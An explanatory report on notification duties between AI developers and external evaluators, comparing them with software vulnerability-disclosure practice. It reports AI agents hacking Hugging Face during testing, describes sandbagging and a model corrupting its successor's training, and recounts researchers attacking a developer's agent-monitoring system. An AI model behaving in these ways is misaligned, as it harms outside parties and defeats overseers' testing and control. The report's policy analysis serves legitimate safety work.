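# Notification duties and information flows between AI developers and external evaluators

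## The parties, the findings and the parts of a notification duty

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let outside organizations test those models and check the evidence for their safety. These organizations are usually called external evaluators, and they sometimes find things that other people need to know about, such as a model's ability to help with a dangerous task. A notification duty is an obligation, set by law, contract or custom, to tell a named party about a finding or incident within a given time.

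Notification duties in AI are new and patchy, but they matter in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents spent several days in July 2026 hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Somebody had to decide whom to tell about the incident and how soon.

### The parties

The developer trains the model, decides when to release it and can withdraw it. The developer sends or receives most notifications, because nobody else can change the model.

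An external evaluator works by agreement with the developer. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do on their own and what risks follow. METR says that it is funded by donations, but that developers provide it with model access and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. Other evaluators are businesses, such as the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators commonly receive money from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the result, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

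An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in the autumn of 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Governments test models through institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and enforce laws through regulators. Notifying an institute is therefore different from notifying a regulator, even when both answer to the same government. The European Union's AI Office combines parts of both roles. It oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and its safety unit writes guidance on testing with government institutes from other countries.

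The remaining parties take no part in the testing. Affected outsiders are the people and organizations that a model acts on, such as Hugging Face in July. Other developers may have the same weakness in their own models without knowing it. The public is exposed to the models' effects and can prepare only for those it has heard about.

One organization can hold several of these roles. METR tests models for developers, partners with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Three months after the attack, Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators. The role in which a party learned something therefore matters. For example, a nonprofit that reads a secret document as a developer's contractor is not free to use it when advising a government.

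### Four kinds of finding

A *dangerous capability* is something harmful that a model can do if a person asks, such as giving a motivated novice the practical help needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to probe ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for this kind of help. While such a model sits unreleased behind safeguards, the developer usually has some time to act, and the natural deadline is the day more people can use it. Governments may need to know sooner to prepare defenses. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues similarly in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that the public should hear of a capability soon after the company notices it, so that people have longer to prepare.

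A full account of a capability can also serve as instructions for using it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, addresses this by making harmless example questions available to everyone and limiting those that spell out hazardous information to restricted tiers of readers. Wildeford's argument still holds, because the public can learn that a capability exists without learning how to use it.

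A *harmful tendency* is something a model does without being asked, or against its instructions. One example is sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its real ability. Evaluators can rarely establish a tendency from one odd transcript. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators to determine after agents misbehave whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

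The first warning is urgent even when the diagnosis is slow. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in models that covertly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. The release date can therefore be far too late a deadline for reporting a tendency. Such a warning also has more recipients, because developers who train their models in similar ways may produce similar behavior. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risk from internal AI agents with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

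A *flaw in safeguards* is a gap in the filters, monitors or barriers that should stop misuse or misbehavior. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several such gaps when they spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, according to METR's *Updates*. The developer should be told about such a flaw first and in full detail, because it can fix the flaw and anyone else with the details could exploit it until then. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends much the same for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model past its safety training. Evaluators can send the method securely to the developer or to a government institute, and give the public a general description that would not let a reader reproduce it. If the same jailbreak works on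 a competitor's model, the competitor needs the details too, but a confidentiality agreement with the first developer may prevent the evaluator from sharing them.

A *testing incident* is an event in which a model under evaluation acts on real people or systems outside the test, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The people or organizations affected have the most urgent claim to be told, since only they can lock their accounts, preserve their logs and warn their users. Even a few hours' delay matters, but nobody has all the facts that early. METR's approach, according to The Decoder, is to run narrower initial investigations so that the public and other parties get basic facts quickly, and to investigate more deeply afterward.

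One event can fall under several of these headings. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into a company's servers has caused an incident, demonstrated a capability, exposed a weakness in the test's containment and perhaps revealed a tendency. The affected company, the developer's engineers, a regulator and rival developers each need different information about the event, at different times.

### The parts of a duty

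A hypothetical contract clause shows the seven parts of a complete notification duty. Suppose an evaluator (the sender) promises to tell the developer's security team (the recipient) within 24 hours (the reporting clock) of confirming that a model has reached an outside system (the trigger). The evaluator must hand over the transcripts (the content) and tell nobody else for 30 days (the confidentiality term). If it stays silent, it loses its access (the consequence).

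In practice, most problems with a notification duty come from its trigger. Logs can show whether a model reached an outside system, but deciding whether it has a dangerous capability takes judgment, usually based on a sample of tasks. ISED gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of scores that statisticians would expect from similar sets of tasks, then runs from 74 to 89 percent. If a contract set the trigger at 80 percent, the evaluator could not say with confidence whether the model had crossed it. The evaluator could run more tasks, but the notification deadline would not start running in the meantime. A duty that begins at reasonable suspicion avoids that delay but leads to more false alarms.

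Who must report also affects when the reporting period starts. If a law obliges only the developer to report, but the evaluator saw the event, the developer's period may not start until the evaluator tells it. An embedded evaluator, who works in the developer's offices, raises the further legal question of whether the developer already "knows" what the evaluator has read there.

ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. That is a sensible standard for a finished report, but requiring all of it in the first message after an incident would slow the sender down. A duty could avoid this delay by allowing a short first notice and requiring a fuller one later.

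A party that fails to notify may face a fine, a lawsuit, the end of a contract, a damaged reputation or no consequence at all. Even faithful notification may achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may not accomplish much if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about developing the models. A clause can easily require notification without imposing the stronger duty to respond.

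### What each side has to tell the other

An evaluator can recognize a reportable finding only if the developer has first told it a good deal, including which version of the model it is testing. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts, and that both are often hard to get. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, finding no problems in the older version provides little evidence about the version customers receive.

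The evaluator also has to know which safeguards are off. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers models both with and without safety measures, including "helpful-only" models, which it trains to answer any request, including harmful ones. A recipe for a toxin from a helpful-only model may be evidence of a capability, but the same recipe from the model that customers will use also reveals a flaw in the safeguards and should be reported that day. The transcripts could be identical, so a tester who doesn't know which model produced them can't tell the two findings apart.

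The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers give adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities, mainly so that they don't waste effort finding them again. The list also helps with notification, because it lets the tester see that a problem is new, or that an old one has come back after the developer reported it fixed. Apollo Research would look beyond the model, since many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behavior.

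The amount of this information that evaluators get has varied between engagements. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a later report, Anthropic showed METR five passages cut from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, under terms that METR had agreed before its embedded access began. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning but are unlikely to notice an incident that the developer left out.

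The developer, in turn, needs to know what the evaluator saw, in enough detail to reproduce it. It cannot always look this up, even though the model usually runs on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, offers some testers "zero-data retention", under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. This keeps the tests from leaking into training, but the evaluator may then hold the only record of a dangerous exchange.

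Evaluators also have security incidents to report. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. If a similar theft involved an unreleased model, the developer would need to know urgently, and the evaluator might be the only one aware of it.

### Law, contract and custom

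Laws bind people whether or not they have agreed to them, and can penalize people for failing to report. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, both require developers to report certain incidents.

A contract binds only those who sign it, and contracts between developers and evaluators have mostly restricted disclosure. OpenAI's assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and submit their publications for its approval. One published excerpt treats the outputs of any model not yet open to the public as confidential. None of the excerpts sets a deadline for telling anyone about a dangerous finding. One of them permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception doesn't cover a report that no law or court order requires.

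Custom fills some of the gaps. Apollo Research follows a published rule of sharing sensitive information with as few people as is practical. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and lets only the researchers on a given evaluation see the model's output. It also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because others could work out by elimination what they do have access to. These precautions are reasonable for a group that holds several competitors' secrets, but they also mean that outsiders can infer nothing from METR's silence about a model, because METR may have found no problem, found one it cannot discuss, or never tested the model. Embedded evaluators have few established customs to follow. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what they should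 see or how they should report what they find.

Unlike the contracted evaluators discussed so far, independent researchers, such as academics and hobbyists who test a model on their own initiative, sign nothing beyond the terms of use that every customer accepts. They can publish immediately, without approval. But they normally have access only to the released product, with its safeguards on, and not to internal documents or staff. They may be unable to tell whether a behavior is new or whether the developer has recently changed the model without announcing it. The developer has not promised to read their reports, and it may close their accounts for the kind of probing it pays contractors to do. Their findings still matter because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many different people start to probe the system.

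## How software security settled who is told about a flaw, and when

Security researchers were finding flaws in other people's software and arguing about whom to tell decades before anyone tested AI models. A vulnerability is a mistake in a product that lets an attacker do something the product should prevent, such as reading another user's files. The person who finds one usually has to rely on the vendor, the company or project that makes the product, to fix it, and the customers at risk don't know it exists. Researchers and vendors gradually worked out customs for this situation, and the first proposals for reporting flaws in AI models borrowed from those customs.

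### From full disclosure to a deadline

Vendors generally wanted to hear about flaws in private and keep them secret until a fix was ready, because publication could give attackers a method they lacked. Advocates of full disclosure wanted to publish everything immediately. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that customers could not defend themselves against a flaw nobody had told them about, and that vendors had little reason to hurry a fix while the flaw stayed secret.

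Google's experience suggests that vendors were slow to fix flaws. For more than a decade before the company set up Project Zero, its team that looks for flaws in widely used products, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, took a middle course. In an October 2000 message to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers discussed new flaws, CERT/CC (2000) announced it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both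 camps.

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day disclosure deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that large organizations already find this deadline tough and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC also opposes waiting indefinitely, arguing that finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act, sometimes with working attack code. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

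In what people now call coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. Project Zero, however, reserves the term for the older practice in which the vendor sets the publication date.

### One report, from finder to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed photograph can take over a phone. She sends a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it to the security contact at the company that makes the image software. Two international standards describe what the company should do next. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, including how the company should receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it should investigate and fix the flaw internally. Art Manion of CERT/CC referred the US Senate to both standards in his testimony, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018).

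If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to act as coordinator. CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the vendor. It counts the 45 days from its first attempt at contact, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, so the vendor can't extend the period by ignoring the email.

The vendor then reproduces the flaw, writes a fix, tests it and ships it. Meanwhile, CERT/CC may tell others it trusts who can help, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. It may also warn operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Before publishing, it tells the vendor what it intends to do. The public notice carries a CVE identifier, a catalog number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The vendor can add a statement to the notice, even one that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment.

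The law does not require these disclosure practices. A researcher is free to tell nobody about a flaw, and a slow vendor faces no fine. Publication serves as the penalty for the vendor's delay, and the researcher can impose it without anyone's permission.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero settled on a 90-day disclosure deadline, which it meant to be ambitious but achievable. In 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days, after some vendors' monthly updates were due just past the deadline. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it.

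Google's *Disclosure timeline for vulnerabilities under active attack* (2013) set a seven-day disclosure deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. Its reason was that attackers compromise more computers each day a flaw stays secret. Since they already know about the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps it from their victims.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws separately from their details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explains that the notice is mainly for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products. A phone maker, for example, might otherwise not learn that a chip supplier had a fix to pass on. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting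 Transparency* page listed six overdue reports, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

AI has since undermined the reasoning behind these numbers. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was dropping both the grace period and the 30-day delay after a patch. Attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of security. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

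Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes on day 90 whatever the vendor has done. At first, this gives a vendor that patches on day 47 more time, since the old rule would have made the details public on day 77. But the limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero can still grant exceptions where delay would help prevent very large-scale harm, and has done so five times in 12 years.

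Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other organizations' software, made a similar change three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic's main reason is that when one model can find a flaw, someone else running another model is increasingly likely to find it too. An embargo, during which those who know of a flaw agree not to publish it, protects people only until someone else finds the flaw.

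### Whether deadlines change what vendors do

The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after publication. It used vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. Its hazard model estimated how likely a vendor that had not yet released a patch was to release one at any given moment, adjusting for differences such as the flaw's severity. Publication raised that likelihood nearly two and a half times.

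For example, a vendor with a constant 1 percent chance of releasing its patch each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5 percent chance would take 40. Real vendors' chances rise and fall, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

The study was observational, so its result may partly reflect differences between the flaws that finders publish and those they report privately. It also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work through the threat of publication.

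The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), which reanalyzes data that Arora and colleagues had shared, gives reason for more caution about the claim that publication speeds up patches. In the raw data, covering 2001 to 2003, published flaws stayed unpatched longer than private ones. The blog suggests that finders tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch, or 63 percent in a revised model, though it concedes that the first model fits the data very poorly. But its statistical output seems to show the opposite, because a positive coefficient in this kind of model means that patches come sooner, and the blog's own averaging gives private reporting a positive coefficient. Unless the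 blog's description reverses the labels in the data, the reanalysis doesn't support the claim.

Project Zero's records provide more direct evidence about deadlines. Between 2019 and 2021, the team reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule, and vendors fixed 351 of them, according to Schoen (2022). The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Only one fix missed its deadline in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that changes in the team's choice of targets could affect the figures as much as changes in vendors' behavior. The data also lack a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline.

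Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, and vendors raised the same concern in 2026, when it consulted them about shorter deadlines. A credible threat of publication probably gets a particular flaw fixed sooner. How much it improves security as a whole is much less certain, because vendors may be delaying fixes for other flaws to meet the deadline.

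### Spectre and Meltdown

The usual disclosure process assumes one finder and one vendor, but several chipmakers had to respond to Spectre and Meltdown, along with operating system makers and cloud providers. These were flaws in the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, and they could let a program read memory it shouldn't have access to.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Intel and other chipmakers about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in June 2017 and gave them 90 days before publication. Alphabet left the chipmakers to decide whether to inform governments, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. Google's Project Zero then extended the deadline, and 216 days passed between the report and publication, the longest delay on its list of exceptions.

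The Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws became public on January 3, 2018. US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, first learned of them from that disclosure, according to a letter from Intel quoted in Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*. Intel had seen no need to tell US officials because hackers had not exploited the flaws, Reuters reported in *Intel delayed in informing U.S. officials about chip flaws until made public* (2018). Intel also said it had followed disclosure guidelines that US-CERT supported, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*.

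Some private companies had known for much longer. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable" that Intel's customers, including Chinese ones, had heard about the flaws before the US government did (Bay News 9, 2018). The worry was that a foreign government might learn of the flaws through those customers and use them while American agencies were still exposed.

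Other lawmakers thought that too few companies had received proper warning. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively could significantly increase the risks. But news of Spectre and Meltdown did leak, and Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

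Intel's position was defensible under the customs of the time. Alphabet left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments, Intel judged that it did not need to, and no rule made either company responsible for telling US-CERT. Manion expected more such cases as supply chains became more connected, according to MeriTalk.

### The EU turns part of the custom into law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these notifications compulsory. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies' approach to disclosure previously relied mainly on voluntary sharing. The Act's reporting duties, in Article 14, took effect on September 11, 2026, while most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

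The duty falls on manufacturers of connected hardware and software, and it has two triggers: a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and a severe incident that affects a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report, due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

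Manufacturers file through a single platform, which passes the notice to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A customer complaint or a media report starts the manufacturer's reporting clock just as an internal discovery does, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The duty also covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports, although manufacturers needn't search these for problems. In July 2026, the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance interpreting the rules. The guidance is not binding, but regulators will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

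The Act leaves much to custom. It doesn't require outside researchers to report anything, and a serious flaw that nobody is exploiting doesn't trigger the 24-hour warning. If Intel was right that nobody had exploited Spectre and Meltdown, the Act would not have required it to tell European authorities about them during the embargo.

### Hired testers and free researchers

Companies also pay penetration testers to attack their systems. The contract specifies which systems to attack and when, and normally requires the tester to report only to the client. These terms are reasonable up to a point, because the client is letting a stranger break in and the report explains how to do it again.

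The arrangement works less well when the flaw is in another company's product. For example, the tester might get in through an unknown flaw in the client's firewall, which thousands of other companies also use. The firewall's maker could protect all of them, but the tester may need the client's permission to tell it. A researcher who had bought the same firewall could report the flaw to the maker immediately and publish it 45 or 90 days later. CERT/CC advises people to check whether a nondisclosure agreement applies and consider its legal implications before reporting a flaw.

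An external evaluator of AI models is more like the penetration tester, except that its client is also the vendor, so the developer will hear about the finding. But the evaluator has usually given up the right to publish without permission, which is what makes a software deadline work. OpenAI's assessors, for example, must submit their publications for the company's approval. A 90-day deadline in such a contract would achieve little unless the evaluator could publish on day 90 without that approval.

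### How far the analogy with AI holds

Some AI findings fit the software model well. A jailbreak is a specific method that others can repeat, the developer can try to block it, and the finder can publish once the block is in place. A testing incident resembles a flaw under active attack because both may already be harming outsiders, so a deadline of hours or a few days makes sense. Dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies are harder to fit into the model.

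A flaw in an AI model may have no patch. A software engineer can often find the faulty lines and replace them. A developer that wants to remove a tendency to deceive may have to retrain the model, and may then be unsure whether the tendency is gone or only rarer in tests. A filter can block dangerous answers without removing the capability to produce them. Software has a milder version of this problem. Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and its publication date no longer depends on the answer. AI evaluators could do the same, but a deadline that developers can't meet may backfire. Vendors warned Project Zero that if it moved too quickly, some companies might decide they would miss the deadline anyway and stop trying.

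An AI developer whose model runs only on its own servers has an advantage over most software vendors, because it can change the model for every user at once or withdraw it altogether. Giving users an extra 30 days to install a patch would serve no purpose in that case. But if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can't recall the copies people already have, and old versions may keep a known flaw indefinitely.

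A behavior found in one developer's model may also appear in its competitors' models. Spectre and Meltdown showed how hard it is to run an embargo among competitors even when everyone agrees what the flaw is. An AI evaluator would first have to find out which other models share the behavior, perhaps without access to them, and its contract may forbid it to tell their developers why it is asking. CERT/CC can warn vendors that may not have the flaw because its role is to coordinate among vendors, but an evaluator under contract to a single developer has no such role unless the contract provides for one.

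Describing a flaw can also be dangerous in itself. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that its reports usually cover only one step in a longer attack, so anyone able to carry out the rest could probably have found another way in. That argument doesn't carry over to a model's answer explaining how to make a pathogen more transmissible. A software exploit also loses much of its value once users install the patch, but the biological instructions would work just as well after the developer had retrained the model, so it may be right to withhold the hazardous details permanently.

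AI findings can also be harder to verify. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero's policy assumes high-quality reports, with flaws that the vendor can reproduce, and accepts that vendors may reasonably treat weaker reports differently. A developer can much more easily dispute a tendency that appears in one run out of 200. CERT/CC's practice of publishing the vendor's disagreement alongside its own assessment seems well suited to such cases, because publication doesn't have to wait for the dispute to be settled.

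Project Zero's early announcements may be the easiest software security practice to adopt for AI, because they show that a finder can publish the existence of a report and its deadline while withholding everything an attacker could use. Willis argues that such notices do little harm because people now expect complex software to contain flaws. Notices about jailbreaks would probably do little harm for the same reason. But a notice that an evaluator had reported a biological weapons capability in a named model would be far more alarming, and developers would have much stronger reasons to oppose it.

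## 2023 to early 2025: tests under nondisclosure agreements and the first proposals for AI flaw reports

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC tested them and Anthropic's Claude for "power-seeking" abilities, such as acquiring resources without human help. The team that ran the tests later became METR. Some people mistook the tests for an audit, and METR corrected this misunderstanding in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

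METR describes both tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. ARC did them under nondisclosure agreements and "didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" to anyone outside the companies, so it needed a company's consent to warn a government about a dangerous capability. No one formally expected the results to affect the decision to release the models.

ARC's access was limited too. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which METR quotes, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas where weakness had held back the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final model itself before anyone could reliably judge the risk. So even if ARC had been free to publish everything,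 it could have told outsiders little about the model that customers were using.

ARC posted an account of both evaluations on March 17, within days of GPT-4's release, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). Given the agreements, ARC presumably had the companies' permission. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks about 40 outside testers by name and adds that taking part is not an endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans. Readers couldn't tell from these acknowledgments whether any of the testers had objected to the model's release.

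### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies publicly promised to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the commitments. The companies would offer bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These weaknesses include "unsafe behaviors", which are outside the usual scope of software security. But the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover flaws that researchers found in GPT-4 or Claude 2.

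The companies also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would share it through a forum that they would set up or join. The text sets no deadline and doesn't list any findings that companies must share. It also leaves out who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out.

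A second version in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), added that any sharing had to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies need to protect customers' data, but a nondisclosure agreement is also a contractual obligation, so this wording would let a company cite one as a reason for not passing on a finding.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

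Confidentiality terms also bound developers' own staff. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

Within a week, OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and would drop the non-disparagement clauses, except where a former employee and the company had both promised not to criticize each other, Quartz reported. This released most former employees from the clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). They could now criticize OpenAI but could still owe it confidentiality about what they had seen.

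On June 4, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections helped little, because those focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. (SB 53 has since given some employees in California statutory protection.)

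The signers asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They accepted that employees should use this route first once it existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. This order is similar to coordinated disclosure, but the letter sets no time limit after which an employee could say that the private route had failed.

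The letter also covers only employees, so even if every company had accepted its terms, an ARC tester would still have needed permission to tell a regulator about GPT-4.

### Proposals to inform governments and outside reviewers

Two early papers discussed who beyond the developer should receive safety information. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) warns that developers may misstate what they know about their models, or avoid finding out. It cites tobacco companies, which hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. The paper proposes "external scrutiny", in which people outside the company test the models and help inform users, civil society and policymakers. These groups need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably does what people intend, and how it affects the world.

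The paper sets out six requirements for such scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Independence bears most on notification. Anderljung and colleagues argue that it requires a developer to give up some control over who the reviewers are, how they are paid, what they examine and who receives their results. A developer that can stop reviewers from informing others can also stop anyone from acting on the findings. By that standard, the ARC pilots were not independent, however honest the testers were. Anderljung and colleagues urge policymakers to promote standard contracts and prevent companies from imposing "unreasonable NDA requirements". They do not say what would count as unreasonable, which is hard to settle because wider access, they warn, could leak dangerous information.

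The second paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), proposes that developers themselves do the reporting. It divides what a developer knows into three categories with different recipients.

| Category | Examples of content | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, training methods, expected uses | Government |
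| Risks and harms | Results of internal and external safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, occasions when internal procedures failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

This division lets competitors learn about risks without seeing commercially sensitive details. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability improvement, so a developer could reasonably classify it either way.

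Other developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which would give them a reason to join. But a company outside the scheme might not hear about a flaw in its own model, and its users would bear the risk. Withholding information from such companies may be acceptable for general lessons about safety, but it seems too risky for a flaw that attackers could use immediately.

Under the paper's proposal, the parts of government that receive reports need the security to keep secrets, the technical skill to understand the reports, the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. A cybersecurity agency might receive some reports and a biosecurity agency others. Independent experts would see the information on risks and safeguards and advise both governments and developers.

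Noam Kolt, the lead author, was one of the GPT-4 testers whom OpenAI thanked, yet in this scheme outside testers don't report to the government directly. Instead, the developer includes their results in its own submission. This is simpler to administer, and the developer can add context that the tester lacks. But the government then depends on the developer to describe the tester's findings fairly, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside scrutiny to solve that problem.

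The United States briefly had a similar rule. An executive order by President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

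### Nicholas Carlini's missing recipient

Researchers who tested models without a contract were free to report what they found, but often didn't know where to send a report. Nicholas Carlini, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described this problem at an online workshop in October 2024, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). His attacks had made a model reveal personal information from its training data and extracted parts of a commercial language model.

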